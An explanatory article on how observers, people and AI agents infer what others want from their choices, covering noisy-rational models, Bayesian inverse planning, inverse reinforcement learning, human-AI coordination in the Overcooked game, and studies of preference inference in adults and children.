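# Inferring what people want: how an AI assistant can help one person, or several at once

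## What does it mean to infer another agent's preferences?

Preference inference means estimating what an agent wants, and how strongly, from its choices, words or other behaviour. For example, an assistant offers a guest tea or coffee, and she takes tea without saying what she likes. She is coming back next week, and the assistant must decide what to bring her. It can use only that one choice and what it already knows about guests and drinks.

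An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants. The guest and the assistant are both agents. The guest is also the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, for instance that the coffee is fresh. Her goal is something she is trying to bring about, such as having a hot drink. Her preferences rank outcomes, and may also specify how much more she wants one than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it is someone's evaluation of one thing relative to another. "Tea is healthier" is therefore not a preference, because it doesn't express what anyone wants, and "she likes tea" is only part of one, because it doesn't say what she is comparing tea with.

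Economists and computer scientists write preferences as utilities, numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. Early economists took these numbers to measure pleasure. Researchers now start from the agent's preferences and choose numbers to fit them, using methods that Frank Ramsey developed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The zero point is arbitrary, so a guest who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 has the same preferences as one who values them at 101 and 100. When the numbers score the steps of a task, researchers call them a reward function.

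### Beliefs, wants and circumstances

The guest's choice of tea is equally consistent with liking tea and with liking coffee but believing that the coffee is stale. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam enjoys wasabi by the spoonful will misjudge what to serve her next time. Belief and desire produce the action together, so an observer who sees only the action can't tell which combination of the two led to it.

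Preferences are also hard to infer because choices depend on circumstances. In another of Thoma's cases, which Beck also discusses, an agent drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. An observer who records these outcomes as "coffee" and "tea" will find her inconsistent. One who records the second as "tea before an important meeting" will find her sensible, but will learn little about what she would drink on an ordinary afternoon. The observer has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes before inferring anything, since people look erratic if the descriptions are too coarse, and no choice is evidence about any other if they are too fine.

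*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) adds another possible explanation for a person's behavior, time inconsistency, where a person plans one thing and does another when the moment comes. However, the people in its experiments more readily explained an agent's actions by its preferences and false beliefs.

### The noisy-rational model

To get from a choice to a preference, an observer needs some assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest one has the agent always pick the best option, which makes a single slip impossible to explain. Noisy-rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, allows slips but makes costly ones rarer:

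P(option) ∝ exp(b × utility of the option)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, only the difference between their utilities matters.

The parameter b, which most papers write as β, sets how reliably the agent picks what it values more. At b = 0 the guest chooses at random, regardless of her preferences. If she values tea one unit above coffee, she takes tea 73% of the time at b = 1 and 95% of the time at b = 3. As b grows without limit, the probability that she takes tea approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for using the exponential form. If an observer knows only that a person settles for "good enough", with results that are on average within some margin of the best available, the exponential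 form is the pattern of choice that assumes least beyond that (in technical terms, it has maximum entropy). A wider margin means a lower b.

Doubling every utility and halving b leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a unit of utility in this model has no meaning until someone fixes b.

The noise also helps with an old puzzle about rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so the drinker seems indifferent at every step, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. A strict ranking cannot represent both facts. In the noisy-rational model, if the whole row spans five units of utility and b = 1, her choice between neighbours is almost 50/50, but she picks the unsweetened cup over the sweetest more than 99% of the time.

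### From one cup of tea to a probability

Bayes' rule lets the assistant use the formula in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose b = 1 and the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the guest values tea one unit above coffee, or coffee one unit above tea.

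If she prefers tea, she takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If she prefers coffee, she takes tea with probability 1/(e + 1), or 27%. The starting odds are even, so after one cup of tea the assistant should be 73% confident that she prefers tea. Each further cup of tea multiplies the odds by e. Two cups make them about 7 to 1, or 88%, and three make them about 20 to 1, or 95%. Each cup of coffee divides the odds by e, so tea followed by coffee returns them to even.

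The arithmetic treats each visit as separate evidence, but three cups of tea during one week with a sore throat should count for little more than one. It also assumes that the guest knew there was coffee. Suppose instead there is an even chance that she thought the coffee had run out, in which case she would have taken tea whatever her tastes. One cup of tea then raises the probability of the tea hypothesis only from 50% to 58%. The probability that she was mistaken about the coffee rises from 50% to 67%, so the assistant has learned more about her beliefs than about her tastes.

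A wrong value of b also causes errors. An assistant that assumes b = 3 for a guest whose b is 1 will be 95% confident after a single cup. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that overestimating b is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour avoids the harm. It also finds that a fitted b can stand in for many systematic biases, which is useful but means that b reflects whatever the model leaves out. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that gives her one fixed destination can account for this only as noise, with a low b, while a model in which people change their minds or drop off a letter on the way can explain why she ran back.

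Finally, the observer must know what the agent was choosing from. If the tray held only tea, both hypotheses predict tea with certainty, so choosing tea is no evidence for either. Jeon and colleagues build a general method on this point. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so her choice is evidence that she didn't want what it was about to do. A row of shoes neatly aligned at the door is also evidence, because somebody took the trouble to align them. An instruction can be treated the same way, as a choice among the things the speaker might have said, once the observer has matched each possible sentence to the behaviour that would satisfy it. The list of alternatives is often a guess, though, and a wrong list can lead the observer to infer the wrong preference even when the formula is right.

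### Predicting, inferring and helping

The example of Sam and her wasabi also helps distinguish three tasks that discussions of this subject tend to confuse. An assistant should predict that she will eat the spoonful, infer that she wants avocado, and help her by telling her what is on the spoon.

The tea example shows the same separation in numbers. The last column of the table gives the guest's expected gain in utility if the assistant brings tea instead of coffee.

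| Cups of tea seen | Probability that she prefers tea | Probability that she takes tea next time | Expected gain from bringing tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 71% | 0.91 |

The guest doesn't always choose the drink she prefers, so an assistant can be more confident about her preference than about her next choice. Even if it knew for certain that she preferred tea, it could predict her next choice correctly only 73% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore write one equation for the probability of a goal given past actions and another for the probability of future actions. The second equation averages over all the goals that are still possible.

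An observer can also predict behavior without inferring preferences. A count of the drinks someone has chosen will predict the next one fairly well as long as nothing changes. Inferring what the person wants helps when something does change. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations or when the obstacles around it moved.

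Helping needs costs and consequences as well as an estimate. Suppose the coffee is ready, tea would take another ten minutes, and the wait would cost the guest half a unit. After one cup of tea the assistant thinks she probably prefers tea and should bring coffee anyway, since 0.46 is less than 0.5. After two cups it should put the kettle on. (It could also simply ask her, which has a price of its own.)

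A machine can sometimes help a person without fully knowing what they want. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine learning from an expert can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, without ever recovering that function. A machine's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that it has worked out what the person wanted. Accurate predictions of the person's behaviour aren't proof either, though inaccurate ones are a warning. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is already known, researchers can't use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

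### Three versions of the same idea

Economists were the first to infer preferences from choices. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure quantities of pleasure and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson wanted to stop treating even rankings as mental states and to define preference by choice. Beck traces the work that followed. Samuelson derived part of the standard theory of consumer demand from consistency conditions on purchases. Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 with stronger conditions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, which is already an inverse method because it works backward from choices to utilities.

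Whether a preference is just a pattern of choice is still disputed. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, wrote that the notion of revealed preference "is unclear and should be abandoned". The main argument against it is the argument from belief, which Sam's wasabi illustrates. Beck adds that if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice. Defenders answer that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that a theory that makes no claims about psychology applies to more kinds of agent. Beck replies that a theory can have this generality and still treat preferences as mental states, if it defines them by their causal role and leaves open what fills that role. For an assistant, the argument from belief seems decisive. The assistant needs to know what the guest will want once she learns that the coffee is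 fresh, and it cannot learn this just from a record of choices she made when she believed the opposite.

Engineers came to the problem separately, through Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on recovering the objective behind optimal control. It entered AI in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell found that the answer is usually not unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Among the rewards that fit, they chose one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They called this a heuristic, and it doesn't show that the chosen reward is what the person had in mind. Within a few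 years several groups had moved on to the noisy-rational model, which doesn't require perfect behaviour.

Psychologists call the human ability to do this theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and preferences to another agent in order to explain and predict what it does. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* traces the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Baker and colleagues modeled this ability mathematically and called it inverse planning, by analogy with vision, where the brain works back from an image to the objects that produced it. Their simulated agent moves through a maze until it reaches its goal, choosing its moves by the noisy-rational rule and incurring a small penalty for each step. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate from the path how probable each goal is. To keep the calculation manageable,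 they assumed that the agent sees the whole maze and so has only true beliefs, which means the model can't account for Sam's mistake.

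## Why does cooperation depend on knowing what the other agent wants?

Helping someone means raising their utility, which is to say making things go better by their own standards. The same act can therefore help one person and annoy another. An assistant that knows nothing about a guest's tastes has no reason to bring her tea rather than coffee, however much it cares about pleasing her.

Even if she says what she wants, her instructions will leave most things out. If she asks for "something hot", she means a drink, in a cup, fairly soon, and she doesn't want the assistant to wake her children while making it. People leave this unsaid because they expect the listener to infer it from the situation and from what the speaker is visibly trying to do. Writing a complete instruction would take longer than making the tea, because it would have to rank every outcome the assistant might bring about.

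When both parties have work to do, each also has to predict what the other will do. If two cooks both go for the plates, nobody fills the pot. A cook who knows what her colleague is trying to achieve can make a good guess at his next move, especially in a kitchen where neither has worked before.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because a cook can also predict a colleague's actions from habit or a rota, without knowing what she wants. Osborn Popp and Gureckis distinguish helping from collaboration in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*. In helping, the two agents have separate goals and one spends effort on the other's, while in collaboration they share a goal. Helping requires some knowledge of what the other agent wants, but collaboration may only require knowing what the other agent will do.

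### A formula for helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), gave the idea of helping a mathematical form. Their helper has this reward function:

helper's reward = w × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's own action)

The weight w (ρ in the paper) sets how much the first agent cares about the other agent's reward relative to its own effort. The first agent helps if w is positive and hinders if it is negative. The reward is an expected one because the first agent has to predict what the other will do next, using a model of how the other plans. Assistance games take this idea to its limit by making the person's utility the machine's only aim.

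In the earlier example, after the assistant has seen the guest take one cup of tea, her expected gain from getting tea instead of coffee is 0.46. Suppose bringing tea takes the assistant 0.3 units more effort than bringing coffee. With w = 1, it brings tea, since 0.46 is more than 0.3. With w = 0.5, her gain counts for only 0.23, so it brings coffee. With w = −1, it would bring coffee even if tea took no extra effort, because it counts her gain as a loss. Before it has seen her choose anything, her expected gain is zero, so a helper and a hinderer would behave the same way.

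Ullman and colleagues tested whether people think about helping in these terms. They made 24 short animations of two agents in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of the two, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. The large agent could push the small one around, and in half of the animations it could also move a boulder. Twenty adults watched 96 clips, which showed each animation from the start to one of four stopping points. After each clip, they judged whether the large agent was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it.

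The model judged the same clips by inverse planning. Ullman and colleagues compared it with a rival that they fitted to the participants' own answers using only ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. Both did well overall, with correlations with people's judgments of 0.83 for the planning model and 0.77 for the cue model (1 would be a perfect match). The gap was wider for telling help from hindrance, where the planning model's correlation was 0.73 and the cue model's was 0.44. When the researchers fitted the cue model to the animations without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgments of the boulder animations was only 0.42. Pushing someone forward, clearing the path and stepping aside are alike in their effect on the other agent's reward, although they look quite different on screen.

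The model's output differed from the participants' judgments in one case. The small agent was almost at the flower when the large one came up, pushed it a step closer and walked off to the tree. People called this helping, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they expect to fail, which their formula doesn't explain either. People seem to give credit for effort on someone's behalf as well as for results.

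Infants may reason in a similar way. Hamlin (2013) sets out a "mentalistic" account, in which infants represent the goals and beliefs of someone who needs help, and of those who help or hinder, and use this to choose helpers over hinderers. Ullman and colleagues describe a simpler explanation for the most basic displays. An infant who sees a triangle push a circle up a hill may favour the triangle only because the circle keeps moving in the same direction. The maze results are evidence against that kind of explanation for adults, but they don't settle whether it holds for infants.

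### What adults do when they can help

It is easier to judge cartoons than to give up something of one's own. Osborn Popp and Gureckis had pairs of strangers play an online farm game and analysed the 314 pairs who finished all twelve rounds. One player earned points only for red vegetables and the other only for purple ones. A player's score was the number of vegetables in her colour delivered to the barn, multiplied by her remaining energy, which walking used up. Carrying a partner's vegetable could therefore only lower her own score, and the instructions did not suggest doing it.

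Players helped each other anyway, and the pairs had a lot to gain. In the researchers' statistical model, a player who helped scored about 6 points less in that round, while a player whose partner helped scored about 30 points more. The odds of helping rose with the size of a player's own backpack (odds ratio 3.82, where 1 would mean no effect). They fell as the partner's nearest vegetable got further away (0.45) and were higher if the partner had helped on the turn before (1.35). Simulated players who always took the nearest vegetable, whatever its colour, didn't show this last pattern, so the layout alone probably didn't produce the reciprocity.

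Two of the researchers' predictions failed. Doubling the energy used by walking for the whole session had no detectable effect on helping, and neither did showing players their partner's score. The researchers also had to change their statistical methods after finding that the data didn't fit the tests they had planned, and some players may have carried the other colour just to finish sooner. The most important result for the argument from cooperation is that players helped on some turns and not on others, even though every player knew from the colours exactly what their partner wanted. Knowing what someone wants makes it possible to help them, but whether people do so depends on what they have to give up and on how the other person has treated them.

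People take their partner's effort into account more readily when they share a goal. Török, Stanciu and colleagues, in *Joint action planning* (2020), sat two people on opposite sides of a large touchscreen. One chose a circle or a square and dragged it home, and the other then had to fetch the matching shape from their own side. If the first person chose the shape closer to them, the second often had further to go. The analysis covered 40 people, who couldn't talk to each other. In 80.9% of 4,000 choices, they picked the shape that minimised the pair's total distance. They hardly tried to even out the work between them, doing so in 51.8% of choices, barely above chance.

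Török and colleagues conclude that people weigh their own effort and their partner's equally, because the plausible ranges for the two weights overlap, though only just. The best estimates give the partner's effort about two-thirds the weight of one's own. In the helping formula, that is a large positive w towards a stranger, although here both people needed the job done.

### Machines in the kitchen

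The best-known evidence about machines comes from Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both then receive the same 20 points.

Programs had by then beaten experts at Go and other games through self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play works for competition but not for cooperation, and gave a small example. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points, and a mistake by the human raises its score to 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects the human to play perfectly aims for 8 points but gets only 1 if the human makes a mistake, so it has to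 anticipate its partner's mistakes.

To test this, they recorded people playing with each other, about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a network to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent to work alongside the copy. Sixty people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the copy scored higher than the agents trained with other machines in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents kept going round in one direction and bumping into people until the people gave way.

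In a kitchen example from Carroll and colleagues, a person and an agent both want to make soup, but the agent has to predict what the person will do. She is standing near the plates and a finished soup, with a half-filled pot close by. The fastest plan is for her to fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. If she goes to serve the soup herself, an agent that assumed she would follow this plan also heads for the plates and gets in her way. A better agent would treat each step she takes towards the plates as evidence that she is serving the soup, and soon go for the onion itself. In this method, called Bayesian delegation, each agent infers which sub-task its partners are doing and picks its own to fit.

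Later work challenged the need for human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and kept untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. A final agent then learned to work with all of them. The different starting points gave it partners with different habits, and the early versions gave it clumsy ones. Without the early versions, soup deliveries alongside a simulated human fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7. In a study with 114 people, teams with the final agent delivered more soup than teams with an agent trained on a human model. People also preferred the final agent, though only narrowly over the one trained on a human model (p = 0.047).

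In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) also trained an agent to handle many conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent scored higher with 25 people than an expert human partner did.

Carroll and colleagues had guessed that self-play might work after all if the agent practised in enough different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, showed that this was largely right. Their agent trained only with itself, on a huge range of randomly generated kitchens. Eighty people then played with it in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than the method of Strouse and colleagues, which had practised in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, which had also practised there and includes a network for predicting the partner's actions. People nevertheless rated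 the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often, so the score alone does not show how good a partner an agent is. Jha and colleagues suggest that following a person's lead lowers the score when the person is playing badly.

The newest of these agents learns from different partners as well as different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also trained it to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next moment, which depends partly on what the partner does. When it played with 73 people, it scored higher than every method they compared it with. Performance fell when they removed the prediction task, though they tested this only with other agents as partners. They could predict people's movements better than chance from the agent's internal state, which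 also roughly tracked how experienced people said they were. The agent also acted on its estimate of its partner's skill. It put its onion in the nearest pot when the partner was well trained, but topped up a different pot when the partner was poorly trained, so that at least one soup got made. Zhang and colleagues say the agent captures a partner's general skill better than the partner's particular intentions.

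Designers of cooperative agents can therefore do without human data, at least in this game. The agents still benefit from some way of anticipating their partners, even without an explicit, built-in model of what those partners want. They are also fragile. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that the agents released by Carroll and colleagues could get stuck when playing with people. In the simplest kitchen, if the human left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents trained with a human model did this too.

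### When the partner wants something else

All these agents learned from a fixed score that they shared with their partner. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known reward function, doesn't infer human preferences in general, and may produce poor partners if the score doesn't match how people approach the task.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example. In one kitchen, the players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained for the score therefore cook only onions, and the agent practises with them. When a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent spoils her plan by cooking the way its training rewarded. The agent needs to give weight to what she wants, because even if it predicted every tomato, it could still treat them as mistakes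 to work around. The paper includes partners that prefer tomatoes in the training, so that the agent learns to adapt to such tastes without necessarily calculating anyone's utility.

### Cooperating without knowing much about each other

The strongest objection to this argument is that people often cooperate with strangers whose preferences they know almost nothing about. Drivers do this when they keep to the same side of the road. A café owner who posts prices for tea and coffee doesn't need to learn a guest's tastes, because the guest can weigh the prices against them herself. Fixed roles work similarly. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues found it most efficient when the partner picked one job and stuck to it, leaving the other job free.

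A convention can even replace the modelling that researchers build into an agent. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, simulated two agents swapping opposite corners of a 3×3 grid. Both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one of them could model the other's beliefs and goals, it foresaw the collision and walked round, and both arrived. But a rule that everyone walks clockwise round the edge would also have prevented the collision, at the price of one extra step for the agent that now goes straight through. (The study comes from researchers at a company, VERSES, and had no human participants.)

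These arrangements work only where someone has already settled what people are likely to want. The rule of the road suits drivers because nearly all of them want to arrive without crashing, and a price list helps only a guest who wants something on it and can pay. Conventions also have to match. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents were bad partners because they had a fixed habit of going clockwise. In the tomato kitchen, the problem is an agent that sticks to the role of filling pots with onions.

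Agents can cooperate without knowing what others want when the task is familiar and the goal is agreed. They can divide the work using conventions, roles or prediction alone. An agent needs to know a person's preferences when it is supposed to help that particular person and her wishes differ from what the rule or score assumes. An assistant is usually in this position, because people ask for help with their own affairs, and no designer can list all of those in advance.

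Even then, the knowledge doesn't make an agent cooperative. In the helping formula, the hinderer uses the same estimate of the other's reward as the helper and differs only in the sign of w. In the maze experiment, one large agent first seemed as if it might be after the flower or the tree, then moved to block the small agent's path. A café owner who learns that a guest would pay double for tea can charge her double. A threat works only if it names something the target would hate to lose, so making one takes as much knowledge of her as buying her a present. Better preference inference makes an assistant more useful to the person it serves, but also makes a manipulator more effective. People therefore have good reason to ask what an assistant will do with its knowledge of their preferences, and who else can use it.

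## How do people work out what others want?

Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she may well like eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, use this example to introduce two explanations of how an onlooker works out what Alice likes.

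One explanation is that people have a rough model of how wants lead to choices and work backward through it, as the assistant did with the guest's tea. Jern and colleagues call this inverse decision-making. The rival explanation is that people rely on surface cues. For example, the evidence that Alice wanted a particular thing is weaker if the option she chose contains many other good things, and stronger if she turned down many options. Someone could learn such cues without thinking about how Alice decides. Psychologists have proposed theories of this kind since 1965, when Jones and Davis argued that a choice reveals most about features that only the chosen option has.

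The two explanations often give the same answer, because a sensible model of choice makes the same cues informative. Jern and Kemp showed in *Decision factors that support preference learning* that one simple probabilistic model captures all the factors that earlier theorists had listed separately. The explanations differ when cues conflict, because a list of cues doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

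### Sorting bags of candy

In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), Jern, Lucas and Kemp asked 43 students to sort 47 cards by how strongly each suggested that a person liked a particular candy, X. Each card showed one or more bags of candy and marked the bag the person had chosen, which always contained X. The top card showed someone who chose a bag containing only X over a bag of four other candies. Cards on which the person took the only bag available ended up near the bottom.

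The researchers' model adds up the utilities of the candies in each bag, applies the noisy-rational formula, then uses Bayes' rule. In a small example from the 2017 paper, each candy is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of being worth 2. The expected value of X before any choice is therefore 1.40.

| Bag chosen | Bags turned down | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B (separate bags) | 1.56 |
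| X | A | 1.51 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |

The calculation produces the effects of extra candies and rejected bags without a programmed rule for either. It also produces the result in the last row, where the choice gives no information about X because X was in every bag.

The model's ranking of the 47 cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to their answers. Two models that each used only half of the calculation did worse. The one that used only how likely the choice would be if X were the favourite had a correlation of −0.51, because it counts taking the only bag as excellent evidence (a person who loved X would certainly have taken it). The one that used only how surprising the choice was had a correlation of 0.74.

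Even with all ten of its features and with weights fitted to the students' own rankings, the cue-based model didn't outperform the inverse model. When the researchers fitted it on some cards and tested it on others, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the inverse model on the same cards.

The results were less clear for bad outcomes. Another 42 students sorted the same cards after learning that the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and judged how well each person seemed to tolerate shock X. The inverse model had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ranking, but a cue model with only two features did better. A single feature described 21 of 39 students better than the inverse model did, though the feature differed between students. On unseen cards, a version of the cue model that guards against overfitting scored 0.88, almost the same as the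 inverse model. The evidence for inverse decision-making is therefore strong for choices among good things but much weaker for choices among bad ones. The 2017 paper appears to reanalyse data from the 2011 students, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

A second experiment in the 2017 paper tested what happens when the cues conflict. Lee takes a bag with X and one other candy, and turns down two bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and turns down two bags of one candy each. Lee gives up more candy, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel's bag has nothing else in it to attract her. The model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, because even if Lee loves X, he could still prefer another bag if it held two candies he likes. Participants also chose Rachel. Darren Newtson had found the same pattern in 1974 but could not explain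 it. With only 20 people judging each pair, the experiment couldn't test the size of the differences the model predicted.

In a third experiment, 30 people judged that someone who chooses X repeatedly likes it more than someone who chooses it once. If people always chose what they liked best, the repeated choices would add no information. The participants evidently expected some inconsistency, which is also an assumption of the noisy-rational model.

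### Squirrel and the red discs

Children make similar inferences before they start school. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applied nearly the same model to several experiments with children. In one, by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five red discs out of a box. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and only 18% red discs for the rest. The experimenter then offered a disc, a flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder and asked which one Squirrel liked.

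Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average they picked Squirrel's toy 0.96 times out of two when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the box and 1.67 times when it was rare. Guessing would average 0.67, and 0.96 wasn't reliably different from that. Squirrel did the same thing in all three conditions, so the children must have considered what else he could have taken. A puppet with no preference would draw five red discs about 3% of the time from the half-and-half box, but only about once in 5,300 tries from the box where they were rare.

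Children also judge how strong a preference is. In a then-unpublished study that Lucas and colleagues describe, 31 preschoolers saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of the children said it preferred A. This is better evidence for the model than the Squirrel result because the model predicted it in advance, while earlier researchers had proposed that children judge only whether someone likes a thing.

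### The student and the food trucks

In the candy and toy studies, as in the 2009 maze model from Baker and colleagues, the chooser could see everything on offer. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a way to infer beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a full version of it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

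The main example is a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but there are only two parking spaces. From his office door he can see the Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched this as a simple animation judged that he wanted Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The Mexican truck never appears on screen, so viewers could not have identified it as his favourite just from what he moved towards.

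The model reaches the same answer by testing many combinations of what the student might want and what he might believe at the start. For each combination, it calculates what he can see at every point, how that should change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take each step, assuming a slight preference for walking less. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck. If he had wanted Lebanese, he would have stayed at the second. If he had wanted Mexican food but believed the far space was empty, he would have had no reason to look there. A taste for Mexican food together with a false belief about where to find it makes his walk likely, so Bayes' rule gives that combination most of the probability, and more once he turns back.

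Baker and colleagues compared this model with one that gives the student only true beliefs, one that ignores the effort of walking, and one that maps his movements directly onto judgments using ten fitted weights. They report that the full model accurately captured people's judgments in two experiments and that the comparisons showed what each part contributed. The student makes the same kind of mistake as Sam did with the wasabi, and people who watch him don't take his lunch as proof of what he wanted.

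### What people will pay

A detour reveals more about someone's wishes when walking takes effort. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue that much of everyday psychology rests on this idea. They propose that, from an early age, people assume others choose the plan with the highest expected reward minus expected cost.

A guest who crosses town for a cup of tea wants the tea more than she minds the journey. If she won't cross the room for it, she doesn't want it much. If she won't cross town, an observer learns little, because she could like tea a good deal and still stay at home.

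Five-year-olds can do this kind of subtraction. They watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were the same distance away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each snack equally often, but the children said it preferred crackers. They could also work out which puppet was unable to climb. Two puppets took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet liked crackers more and that the other liked both equally. They said the one that liked crackers more couldn't climb, although neither had tried. Only that puppet had a reason to climb, so something must have stopped it.

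Two-year-olds consider effort when they judge how nice someone is. In one experiment, they saw two puppets, one of which could work a musical toy on the first try while the other needed several. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less competent puppet nicer, since helping would have taken it more effort.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that this is a theory of what people assume about each other, so it could be right even if nobody maximises anything. Different combinations of costs and rewards can also explain the same action. A woman who walks an hour to a café may love its coffee, or she may love walking. The researchers suggest that people start by treating actions as costs and outcomes as rewards, and reconsider only when that fails to explain what they see.

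### Slow choices

How long someone takes to choose is another clue. A guest who says "tea" at once probably cares more about having tea than one who looks back and forth between the pots. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues expect people to waver when two plans have similar utilities, so an observer can treat wavering as a sign that the utilities are close.

Gates, Callaway, Ho and Griffiths (2021) studied this kind of inference, in which a slow choice suggests a weak preference. The drift-diffusion model makes the link between time and preference precise. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better until the running total reaches one of two limits. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed v that depends on the difference in utility. If each limit lies at a distance a from the starting point, and the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, then:

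P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

If a is 1 and v is half the difference in utility, this is the noisy-rational formula for two options with b = 1. The drift-diffusion model also predicts how long a choice takes. On average, a choice takes 92% as long when the options differ by one unit of utility as when they are equally good, and 60% as long when they differ by three units. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the difference from the time, though one slightly quick answer is weak evidence.

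Response times can also reveal preferences that choices alone don't. Suppose the guest takes tea over coffee immediately, and tea over juice only after a long pause. Her choices don't show how she ranks coffee and juice, but the times suggest that she prefers juice, because it was harder to turn down.

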